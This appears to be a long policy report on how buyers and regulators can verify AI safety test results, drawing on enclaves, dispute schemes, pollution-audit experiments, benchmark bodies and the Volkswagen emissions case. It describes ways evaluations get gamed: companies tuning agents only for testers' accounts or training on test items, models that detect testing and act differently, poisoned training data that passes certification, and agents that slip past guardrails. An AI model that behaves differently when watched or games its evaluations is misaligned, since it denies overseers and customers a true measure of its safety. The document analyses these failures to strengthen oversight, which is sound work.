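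Their prototype took 42 seconds to start and made builds about 14% longer, or up to 68% longer with stronger sandboxes. A harness that normally compiles in ten minutes would take about 12. The prototype compiled large projects, including the Clang compiler, without changes to their code. An attestable build would remove most of the obstacles that Wilde and colleagues met, and would take far less effort than five weeks of an employee's time.

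The method also works when the source code is secret. The buyer learns that the harness came from source code with a certain hash, but can't read the scoring rule. An auditor who has read the code could publish its hash, but the buyer would have to trust that auditor.

The signature can still be trusted only if the hardware is secure. In a report dated October 2025, Hugenroth and colleagues described current enclaves as giving strong protection against physical attacks, but the TEE.fail attack appeared that same month. A company with a stolen key can sign a false statement about the build as easily as one about the score, so the build has to run on a machine that the company doesn't own. For ordinary software, Hugenroth and colleagues suggest repeating a reproducible build in several vendors' enclaves, so that readers are protected if at least one vendor's enclave is secure.

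### Disputes as a backstop

Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, assume someone will eventually steal a signing key. In their design, users provisionally accept an answer as soon as the chip signs it. Challengers can then repeat the calculation and open a dispute, which the parties narrow down by bisection. A blockchain program also requires a zero-knowledge proof for fewer than 1% of answers, chosen at random. A thief with the key can sign a false answer but can't make the real model produce it, so the thief should lose the dispute.

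Chan and colleagues put the cost of publishing the data and checking the chip's signature at about $0.07 per request, or $35 for the office agent's 500 requests. They price checking a proof at $45, so proving one answer in a hundred would add $0.45 per request. They simulated the GPUs and took the enclave's slowdown from NVIDIA's figures, so the costs are estimates.

The random proofs are too rare to protect a safety certificate. In the published procedure, the program selects about one batch of answers in a hundred and requires a proof for one answer in it. If the 500 answers form one batch and the company rewrote ten of them, the chance of catching a rewritten answer is 1% × 10 ÷ 500, or one in 5,000. Deterring a $1 million forgery at those odds would take a bond of about $5 billion.

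Nearly all the protection therefore comes from the challengers. Chan and colleagues assume that one honest watcher makes detection almost certain. But watchers face the verifier's dilemma here too, and they need the weights and bit-identical answers. The company chose an enclave partly to keep its weights secret, but it could give them to a few vetted challengers, who could repeat the whole test on their own machines before the certificate took effect.

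## Re-execution by an independent party

If vetted outsiders repeat the test before a certificate takes effect, buyers don't have to rely on a stranger noticing a forgery. But the outsiders must be free to report a different score, which depends on what they control during the test and on who chooses and pays them.

### What the outsider controls

A tester can be independent in name and still rely on the company for almost everything. The office-agent company might keep any of these five things in its own hands:

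| What the company keeps | What it can still do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The artifact | Show the tester a more cautious agent than customers get | The tester gets the files and checks their hashes |
| The machine | Swap answers before the harness receives them | The tester runs the agent on another machine |
| The harness | Count half-refusals as refusals | The tester reads the code and scores the answers again |
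| The test set | Train the agent on the requests, or choose easy ones | The tester writes new requests |
| The right to publish | Hire several testers and show buyers the best report | Both sides agree beforehand to publish every result |

A tester who uses the company's online interface sees only the text of each reply, which doesn't prove which model wrote it. The company knows which account belongs to the tester, so it can add the cautious paragraph to the system prompt for that account alone. The tester will then count about 490 refusals out of 500 and report them in good faith, while the agent that customers use would refuse 475 of the same 500.

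The tester can check for this by also buying the product under an ordinary customer's name. Telling a 98% refusal rate from a 95% one takes about 640 independent answers from each account, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of catching the difference. That would cost about $500. But a new customer who sends hundreds of harmful requests looks like an attacker, and the company may block the account, so it is better to get the files.

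Re-running the files on another machine doesn't help if the harness is lenient, because the harness alone can change a score as much as it did for GPT-6 Astra.

The tester's right to publish is easy to overlook in a contract, but without it a company can withhold unwelcome reports and hire one tester after another. If each does a single run, about one in 50 will pass the 95% agent by luck. If each applies the ten-run rule, each tester's chance of doing so drops below one in 20,000. The company is then very unlikely to get a lucky pass, but it can still keep looking for a lenient tester.

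### Repeating the developer's test or writing a new one

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of firms that develop advanced AI models, distinguishes two kinds of outside check. In *confirmation*, assessors examine the developer's own test, sometimes by running it again. In *robustness* assessments, they apply methods they choose themselves, including attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

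Full repeats are expensive, so assessors more often repeat only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these repeats often reveal coding errors, biased scoring or a model that is highly sensitive to small changes in wording. To run them, assessors need nearly the same version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which are often hard to get.

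Like a public re-run, confirmation of the office agent's result would not reveal that the agent had been trained on the 500 requests, and it would reveal a bad scoring rule only if somebody read the code. A new test could expose both problems, but its result is harder to interpret. If the tester writes new requests, scores them by a stricter rule and gets 92%, the company can say that the requests were harder or the rule was unfair.

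The tester can answer this by changing one thing at a time:

1. Repeat the company's test unchanged. A much lower score suggests an invented or lucky result.
2. Score the same answers again by the stricter rule. This costs almost nothing, because the answers already exist, and any drop comes from the scoring.
3. Send the company's requests again in different words. A large drop suggests that the agent memorized them.
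4. Send new requests. A further drop may mean only that they are harder, so the tester should also try them on a few other agents.

The Forum's report also covers outsiders who help a developer design its own tests. Their help adds expertise but doesn't check the developer's claims. The report allows "internal assessors" to carry out open-ended assessments if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original ones. An employee may well find problems that colleagues missed, but a buyer who doubts the company has little reason to trust another of its departments.

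### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence on who should choose and pay the checker comes from audits of factory pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment they ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions in three seasons each year and reported to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for filing false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were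 probably not taking all the measurements.

The study covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. About half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, or about $900 at the time.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits *back-checks*.
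- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty in the two groups:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors placed just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
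| Particulate readings that back-checks placed there | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it).

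Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from better auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than plants under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few extreme readings at plants under the old rules make the estimated reduction larger. When the researchers cap those readings, it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

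Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. This suggests that the bonus helped by itself, but every auditor in the scheme got it at the same time, so Duflo and colleagues treat the comparison as non-experimental.

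### What carries over to software

An auditor who depends on the audited firm for repeat business has the same motive to please it whether the audit measures a factory's smoke or a program's refusals, so the rules on who chooses and pays the auditor carry over most directly. A regulator or trade association could collect $2,000 with each application, choose the tester at random and pay the same fee whatever the result. In Gujarat, limits on repeat audits and the threat of decertification did not keep auditors honest while plants still chose and paid them.

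Back-checks should work better on software than on industrial plants, because a plant's emissions can change for innocent reasons between the audit and the back-check, while an artifact with the same hash has not changed. If one tester reports 4,860 refusals in ten runs and a second counts 4,750, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Repeating a fifth of all checks would add $400 to the cost of each certificate.

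A regulator could also look for suspicious clusters of scores, as the researchers did. If a company's agent succeeds 95% of the time and the company repeats the test until it passes, about 72% of its published scores will be 485 or 486. For honestly tested agents that succeed 97% of the time, the figure is about 36%. A hundred certificates with a score of 485 from one developer would therefore justify a closer look, though a single one would not prove cheating.

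Independent tests are also more reliable when the company can't tell it is being tested. Gujarat's plants knew when the auditors were coming and could have switched on their pollution controls for the day, as Duflo and colleagues acknowledge. A software company that recognizes the tester's account can similarly switch on its safeguards whenever that account is in use.

Other features of the experiment are harder to copy. The regulator already punished plants, citing about a quarter of them and having utilities disconnected at about a tenth in the year before the study. If nobody acts on a failed safety test, an honest report may change little. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year. With only three qualified testers, drawing lots gives the company a one-in-three chance of getting the most lenient one.

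Auditors and back-checkers also used the same equipment and standard procedures. AI testers have no such standards, and the Frontier Model Forum says this makes their results hard to compare. A bonus for matching the back-checker could reward testers for copying the back-checker's methods, including any mistakes. It would be safer to pay for accuracy only when testers repeat a fixed test, and to pay a flat fee when they design a new one.

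### How benchmark bodies police self-run results

Computer makers also test their own products and advertise the scores. The scores measure speed rather than safety, but the makers have the same reason to inflate them. The bodies that publish the results have developed rules to prevent this.

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) sets tests for database systems and similar products. It used to recommend independent audits, but Tech Monitor reported that it made them compulsory, at the manufacturers' expense, after some manufacturers had used special settings to improve their scores. TPC certifies individual auditors, who must normally score at least 85% on a written exam, serve an apprenticeship and pledge to work independently. Its main benchmarks still require an audit, but for some others a board of TPC members can check the result instead.

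TPC's *Submission Checklist* tells a company to contact "an auditor of your choice" before its performance runs. Plants in Gujarat also chose their own auditors under the old rules. TPC partly makes up for this by letting rivals inspect the result. The company must publish enough detail for another member to recreate it, and any member can challenge it during a review period, which TPC's *Disclosure Requirements* puts at sixty days for one older benchmark. A company can't avoid scrutiny by publicizing a flawed result and then withdrawing it, because withdrawal doesn't end the review.

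TPC's fines are small. A major policy violation normally costs a member $500 to $2,000, or up to $10,000 if the member has a recent record of misusing results in publicity. Under the deterrence formula for bonds, a $10,000 penalty would deter the office-agent company only if the chance of exposure were about 99%. Embarrassment is probably a stronger deterrent. TPC keeps a withdrawn result on its public list for 120 days, along with the reason, and can issue a press release about a serious violation.

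Once TPC accepts a result, members can't raise new technical objections unless they involve fraud or serious violations, because TPC prefers to devote its limited resources to current results. This rule would be a poor model for safety, because an unsafe agent can keep causing harm for as long as people use it, whereas a slow database is soon out of date.

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, or SPEC, relies on disclosure and review by its members. It says it "does not perform any testing of its own". If a licensee publishes a score from SPEC CPU 2017, a set of processor tests, any member can ask for the raw file, which must be available within ten working days.

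SPEC guards cheaply against lucky runs by requiring a score to come from the median of three runs or the slower of two. If the office agent had to pass two consecutive runs, a company with the 95% agent would need about $515,000 on average to get a lucky pair, even if it abandoned each pair after a failed first run. A company with an honest 97% agent would spend about $1,000. These figures assume that the answers are independent and that the company can't combine passes from different pairs.

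SPEC also requires a maker to publish a new result if it tested a system before it went on sale and then learns that the final version is more than 1.75% slower. The old result no longer complies. After the product ships, SPEC only encourages an updated result. For an agent whose system prompt changes every week, most of the risk comes after shipping.

An accurate measurement can still mislead, as SPEC's largest known clean-up shows. In February 2024, SPEC added a note to SPEC CPU 2017 results produced with certain versions of Intel's compiler, the program that turns source code into a form the processor can run. The compiler apparently contained an optimization aimed at one of the benchmark's tasks. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) gave the first count of affected results, which the site raised to more than 2,500 the next day. Tom's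 Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* put it at more than 2,600. Club386's *Intel is accused of cheating its CPU performance but not by AMD* cites an estimate that the optimization raised one overall score by 9% and another by about 4%.

Anyone who had repeated those tests with the same compiler would have got the same inflated scores. TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* says the investigation grew out of an internal audit at SPEC. For the office agent, the equivalent would be special training on the published requests, which an outsider who repeats only the company's test can miss.

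MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software, goes further than SPEC by having auditors reproduce results. MLCommons' *MLPerf Audit Guidelines* let the auditor choose any or all of the benchmarks and require the company to help reproduce scores "reasonably close" to those it submitted. The auditor may also ask for evidence that the software is publicly available or soon will be, which makes it harder to submit a version built only for the test. But the runs take place on the system the company tested, and "reasonably close" is open to dispute, so a safety certificate with a two-point margin would need a numerical tolerance.

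### Outside testing of AI models in late 2026

Some outside organizations already test AI models before release, mostly with their own methods. TNW reported in September 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release with OpenAI's filters for cyber requests switched off, an option users of the public product don't have. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. METR could say only that the model's result was at least 16 hours, because its tasks don't give reliable measurements beyond that.

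An outside run can contradict one of a developer's figures and support another. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test created by the research group Epoch AI. The released model scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. TechCrunch pointed out that OpenAI's original results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's.

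Epoch suggested several innocent explanations for the gap, including a more powerful harness at OpenAI, more computing time and a different set of problems. A customer who read only the headline would still have expected more than the released model delivered. A certificate that identified the artifact, harness and test set by hash would have made the difference much easier to explain.

Developers have recently promised outsiders more access. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that breaks it mainly risks its reputation.

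Legislators can also regulate the auditors. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. A register would make it easier to pick auditors at random and to exclude those who file false reports, but it wouldn't by itself stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors.

### What checking a fifth of certificates achieves

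A scheme could save money by checking only a random sample. If outsiders check one certificate in five at $2,000 each, the average cost is $400 per certificate. The office-agent company then has a 20% chance of exposure, assuming the check always catches its 95% agent. With $1,000,000 to gain, it would profit from forgery on average unless the penalty exceeded $4,000,000.

| Share of certificates checked | Average cost per certificate | Penalty needed |
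|---|---|---|
| 20% | $400 | $4,000,000 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 80% | $1,600 | $250,000 |
| 100%, before any sales | $2,000 | None |

These penalties apply only if a failed check cancels the company's whole gain. If the company sells for months before the check fails and keeps the money, the penalty must exceed $5,000,000 when the chance of exposure is 20%.

A startup may be unable to pay even $4,000,000. Checking every certificate before sale costs $1,600 more per certificate than checking a fifth of them, or 0.16% of what the certificate is worth, and doesn't depend on the company's ability to pay a fine. Sampling makes more sense for low-value certificates. If a certificate is worth only $5,000, a full check would cost 40% of its value, while a 20% chance of a check and a penalty above $20,000 would make forgery unprofitable on average.

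In Gujarat, every eligible plant was supposed to have an audit, and the colleges repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings to check the auditors. The 20% figure therefore doesn't show that testing only a sample of developers is enough. Copying the full arrangement for the office agent would require an outside test of every certificate and a second test of every fifth one, at an average cost of $2,400.

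### When the tester sides with the developer

A tester earns $2,000 for checking a certificate worth $1,000,000 to the company, so the company could offer the tester a $200,000 bribe, 100 times the fee, to ignore a forgery. If back-checkers repeat only one check in five, the tester must stand to lose more than $800,000 to be deterred from taking that bribe, by the same formula as for the company. A small testing firm may not have that much to lose.

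Drawing testers by lot makes bribery riskier because the company can't build a relationship with a tester in advance, and any bribe it offers to an honest tester gives that tester evidence of fraud. Requiring two testers who don't know each other's identity would increase the risk further and cost another $2,000.

Most capture is probably less blatant. A tester who wants to be hired again may give the company the benefit of the doubt on close calls, and a reputation for leniency attracts business. Duflo and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from credit-rating agencies. Two agencies rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors, and their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

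A tester's need for access can have the same effect as being paid by the developer. A research group that needs early access to the next model may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result about this one. Paying testers from a central fund wouldn't remove this pressure, because developers, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them. The tester also needs a right of access that the developer can't withdraw after a bad report.

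Embedded evaluators are the hardest to keep impartial. They can see logs, question engineers and notice discarded runs that outsiders would never hear about, but they work every day with the people they judge. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. Their own results are more hopeful, since the same audit firms reported more honestly under better incentives. But the auditors they studied, in Gujarat, visited each plant for only about a day in each of three seasons. An evaluator who stays for months may need a fixed term and an employer that the developer doesn't pay.

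### Too few testers

The Frontier Model Forum says that few organizations can assess the most advanced models rigorously and securely. The work requires people who understand both AI and a field such as biology or computer security, and few do. NTIA considers it impractical to require certification of every AI system.

The shortage is much less serious for repeating a fixed test. A specialist designs the requests and the scoring rule once, and a competent technician can then run them on any number of agents. If a check takes one person two days and a year has 220 working days, each technician can do 110 checks a year, so 5,000 certificates would need about 45 technicians. TPC's exams and apprenticeships show one way to train them, but TPC can also limit the number of auditors to keep standards high, which would make the shortage worse.

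Scarce experts could then concentrate on new tests and on models that might do serious harm. But customers who see "audited" on a website may think an expert has looked for everything that could go wrong, when a technician has only repeated 500 requests and confirmed the company's score.

### Secrecy and delay

A company may refuse to hand over its weights because anyone who stole them could copy the whole product. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need and protecting the weights. If the tester gets only an online interface instead, the company still controls the artifact and can choose which agent answers.

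Several arrangements partly avoid both problems. The tester can bring a clean computer to the company's premises, check the hashes of the files, run the test without a network connection and erase the disk before leaving. A confidential test in an enclave, like the Gemini pilot, can also protect the tester's requests. Both cost more than online access. A very large model may also need many specialized machines, which the tester can't carry in. The tester could rent them from a cloud provider that neither side owns, but the company would then have to trust that provider with its weights.

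Testers who use the company's interface reveal their requests to the company, so they should write new ones for each check.

Delay may cost more than the check itself, since each week of waiting costs the office-agent company about $19,000. A company can avoid much of this delay by booking the tester before it finishes the agent. TPC lets companies advertise a result once an auditor or a board has certified it, even if it is still under review. A safety scheme could do the same and show buyers a provisional label until the review ends.

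Weekly changes to the system prompt are a bigger problem. Fifty outside checks a year would cost $100,000, a tenth of the certificate's value, and the agent would always have a check pending. The company could have the first version checked in full and let the tester check a random fifth of later versions without warning, for about $20,000 a year. Customers would then sometimes use a version that no outsider had tested, so the certificate should name the last version an outsider tested and the date of that test.

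## What a genuine test result leaves unproved

Suppose the office-agent company behaves honestly. It improves its agent, runs the test once and gets 487 refusals out of 500 requests, and an outside tester who repeats the run gets 486. Nobody can reasonably doubt the score. But a customer wants to know whether the agent will help an employee trick a colleague out of a password next month, and the score helps answer that only if next month's requests resemble those in the test.

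Showing that an agent refused at least 97% of these requests doesn't show that it is safe in use. Public re-runs, challenge bonds, trusted hardware and outside repeats all provide evidence about the score, but evidence about safety in use has to come from a different or better test. *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford University's HAI institute, suggests asking what the seller claims, what was tested, and whether the two match.

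A genuine test result may not match a model's performance in use, even if customers send the same kind of request as the test did. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on schemes that use zero-knowledge proofs to certify a model on a fixed set of test data. An attacker who engineered the training data could certify a model at over 99% accuracy on the audit set when it scored under 30% on fresh samples of the same kind, even though the cryptography worked as designed. The paper also proposes a protocol that closes this gap, but only for data of the same kind as the audit set.

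### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Carmakers in the United States certify to the EPA that their vehicles meet emission limits, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. From model year 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and turned the full emission controls on only during the test.

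The people who exposed this weren't looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), according to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers it hired. It paid West Virginia University about $69,000 for the work (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). Between March and May 2013, the team tested three cars sold in the US.

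*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 15 May 2014) reported tests of three diesel cars. Two of them went through the official test cycle on rollers at CARB's laboratory. The team also drove all three on five routes in California while a portable instrument measured the exhaust. The NOx limit is about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

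| | Official cycle, CARB's laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Car B | 0.016 g/km, under 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |

The report doesn't name the makers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both cars as Volkswagens. Innocent causes don't explain the high emissions well. The engines were already warm on the road, which should have lowered emissions, and the team had checked each car for fault codes and found none.

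Still, a high reading on the road doesn't prove that a car recognizes tests. The third car mostly stayed within the limit but exceeded it about tenfold on a hilly route. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, by Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, reports later road tests by the same university, in which Jeep diesels emitted 4 to 8 times the limit and Ram pickups up to about 25 times. Thompson and colleagues drew conclusions only about the three cars they had tested. Outsiders learned the cause in Volkswagen's case when its engineers admitted it to CARB on 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the report.

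According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the agency issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015 for the 2.0-litre diesels, which emitted up to 40 times the limit. A second notice followed on 2 November for 3.0-litre models, which emitted up to nine times the limit. The case eventually covered about 590,000 vehicles. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

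### Why an outsider must be free to change the test

CARB is independent of Volkswagen, and it had its own laboratory and no reason to flatter the cars. They passed there anyway, because the laboratory ran the official cycle. None of the four remedies would have done better if it had covered only that cycle:

- A stranger who repeated it would have confirmed the result.
- A challenger who disputed the result would have lost the deposit.
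- A chip that signed a hash of the engine software would have reported the same hash in the laboratory and on the road, because the same software ran in both places.

Repeating a test exactly even helps software that recognizes tests, because it provides a fixed pattern to look for. The West Virginia team found the problem because its contract let it drive the cars up a mountain. A tester checking a safety certificate needs the same freedom to vary the conditions, which matters more here than reproducing the developer's exact score.

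US regulators drew this lesson quickly. EPA (2015) told manufacturers in a 25 September letter that, in addition to the standard cycles, it might test any vehicle using driving cycles and conditions that drivers could reasonably expect to encounter. CARB announced enhanced testing the same day. Less than six weeks later, CARB's *Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations* reported that recent tests had produced evidence of the software in the 3.0-litre models.

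The US legal definition of a "defeat device" already referred to normal use. Muncrief, German and Schultz (2016) quote the definition, which covers, with some exceptions, devices that make emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can expect to meet. A safety certificate could include a similar promise that nothing in the agent makes it refuse less often in ordinary use than under test. Liability would then cover any such difference, but somebody would still have to detect it.

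Changing the test once may not be enough. On a drive of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, car B averaged six times the limit, but stayed below it on flat stretches in cruise control at about 120 km/h. A tester whose only road test was on a flat motorway could have passed the car.

New tests are also noisier. Car B averaged 0.26 g/km on the long drive, with a standard deviation of 0.21 because the hills and traffic varied. The car was so far over the limit that this variation didn't matter, but it would matter for the office agent, whose original version missed its pass mark by only two points. Exact repetition is therefore still the better way to settle a dispute about a score.

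### Two agents with the same test results

*Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* (Liu, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) gives a general version of the problem. It calls an agent's rule for choosing its next action a *policy*, and what the agent has seen so far a *history*. Suppose that in use the agent also meets histories that the test never produces, and that nothing rules out its behaving differently there. Then for a safe policy there can be an unsafe one that acts the same way on every history the test can reach but fails on the untested ones. Both produce the same test transcripts with the same probabilities, so no analysis of those transcripts can tell them apart.

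For example, suppose each of the 500 requests starts a new conversation, but in customers' offices one harmful request in ten comes after 20 or more harmless messages. Two agents behave as follows:

| | Refuses in a new conversation | Refuses late in a long one | Refuses in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Agent B | 97% | 0% | 87.3% |

Agent B lets through more than four times as many harmful requests in use. If the two agents answer identically in new conversations, they get the same score on every run, so repeating the test wouldn't distinguish them, even in a perfectly secure enclave.

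Liu shows that if a test rarely reaches the bad histories, the number of test episodes needed grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the chance that one episode reaches them. If one in 500 requests in a tester's pool comes late in a long conversation, the tester needs about 1,500 requests, or three runs costing $600 in total, for a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one in a million does, the tester needs about three million requests, which cost $1.2 million, more than the certificate is worth. Even including one may not be enough, because Agent B already fails about 15 times in every run, and one more failure won't stand out unless the tester sorts the failures by length of conversation.

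*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) similarly concludes that testers who see only a model's answers can't determine its risk if users often meet conditions that the test hardly sampled. Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't remove this barrier, but examining the model's internals can.

The 500 answers don't support the assumption that an agent behaves alike in similar situations. *The limits of black box evaluations*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses deliberately unrealistic examples to argue that evaluations are useful but need assumptions to support them. Real agents may well usually behave alike in similar situations, which could make agent B seem contrived. But Volkswagen's cars were a real counterpart of agent B, and some AI models also infer that someone is testing them and then behave differently.

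### Assumptions that link a test to use

Liu calls an assumption that connects tested histories with those in use a *bridge*, and holds that a test result can certify safety in use only with one. Liu names three kinds and leaves room for others. The examples here are for the office agent:

| Bridge | Example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A wider test | Put harmful requests at every point in long conversations | Customers find uses that nobody tested |
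| A limit on how the agent can vary | Make the product start a new conversation for every request | An update removes the limit |
| Trusted evidence other than behaviour | Have an outsider inspect the program for anything that depends on the length of a conversation | Model weights are much harder to read than ordinary code |

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose requiring developers to publish such assumptions and have outside experts review them. They write mainly about tests of whether a model *can* do something dangerous. Developers who rely on these tests have to assume that they thought of every way the model could cause harm, that the test tasks adequately represent the real ones, and that the testers brought out the model's full ability. They think developers might be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is people misusing the model, but see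 no way to do so at present when the danger is the model causing harm on its own.

They would halt AI development wherever a developer can't justify its assumptions. Since they believe many assumptions fail today, this would stop a lot of work, and readers who think the danger is remote will find that too much to give up. Publishing the assumptions is a much smaller demand, and readers can support it without accepting the halt. The office-agent company would have to write "we assume that customers send harmful requests only at the start of a conversation", and many customers could see for themselves that this is false.

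Developers can also measure how well test results predict a model's behaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, all at OpenAI, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted several kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the counts with what happened after release. This method relies on users writing much the same way after the release as they did before it.

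Where the rate of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts picked because they had caused trouble before, got seven right. But for GPT-5.4 the simulation wasn't reliably better overall than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst error was a factor of 21, for a behaviour called calculator hacking. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated set-up and the real product. With a perfect set-up, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5, so the assumption about users was fairly accurate.

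Even an error of 2.5 times in either direction is too large for a pass mark of 97%. If the company forecast that 3% of harmful requests would get through, the true figure could be anywhere between 1.2% and 7.5%. An agent that uses tools is also harder to simulate than a chatbot, because the simulation has to reproduce the files and mailboxes the agent works with. But an outside tester could use the method without access to the company's logs, because it gave weaker but still informative forecasts with public collections of conversations.

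### Proof that a guardrail ran

Trusted hardware can produce evidence during use as well as during the test. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to *guardrails*, separate programs that check an agent's messages and block those that look harmful. The enclave loads a public program containing the guardrail, and the chip measures it. The developer then loads its private agent, and everything the agent receives or sends passes through the measured program. For each reply, the chip can sign a document containing the measurement and a hash of the request and the reply. A customer who checks this document knows that the guardrail ran before the reply was sent, without seeing the agent's system prompt.

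The office-agent company could therefore keep editing its system prompt every week without voiding the proof. In the researchers' tests, customers' checks detected all ten changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 attempts to alter the signed document, and all 100 attempts to alter the reply. Generating replies and checking them took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour, or roughly $1,700 a year, instead of about a cent an hour.

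The content guardrail they used, Llama Guard 3, was much less impressive at spotting unsafe messages. Its *precision* was 0.59, meaning that 59% of the messages it flagged really were unsafe. Its *recall* was 0.54, meaning that it caught 54% of the unsafe ones. The F1 score combines the two into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 ÷ (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56.

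Of 100 unsafe messages, the guardrail would miss 46, and the customer could get a valid proof for each miss. It would also flag about 38 harmless messages for every 54 unsafe ones it caught.

Jin and colleagues warn against reading or advertising the proof as a proof of safety. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can test its agent privately and adjust it until its harmful messages get past the guardrail. The agent isn't measured, so if the surrounding program lets it run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. In the experiments, Llama Guard also ran on an outside service that the enclave's program contacted over the internet. The proof covered only the code that made the call, so customers had to trust the service to run the right model.

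A weak guardrail can still be worth having. The original agent refuses 95% of harmful requests. If the guardrail caught 54% of the rest, 2.3% of harmful requests would get through, and the agent and guardrail together would meet the 97% pass mark. This assumes the guardrail misses requests independently of the agent. Politely worded requests that fool the agent will probably fool the guardrail more often than independence would imply.

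### When a narrow result is worth having

No test covers everything, but a genuine result on 500 requests is better than a developer's word. Liu accepts that behavioural tests help find faults and estimate risk for the kind of use they sample. Barnett and Thiergart would run them even where nobody can justify the assumptions. The Volkswagen laboratory result was also informative, because it showed that the cars' emission controls could keep NOx well under the limit, which made it hard to blame the road readings on bad hardware.

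A narrow result is most useful when the test closely matches the use. If a bank draws the 500 requests at random from those its own staff have sent, and its agent handles nothing else, the score is a good guide to how the agent will perform next month. A narrow result also helps a company compare versions of its agent. If last week's version refused 487 of the requests and this week's refuses 460 of the same ones, the new system prompt has probably made the agent worse at refusing, whether or not the requests resemble real ones.

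Applying a test result to real use takes fewer assumptions when an agent fails than when it passes. If an agent writes a password-stealing email during a test, it can do so for a customer who sends the same request. A narrow test is therefore a much safer basis for rejecting an agent than for accepting one.

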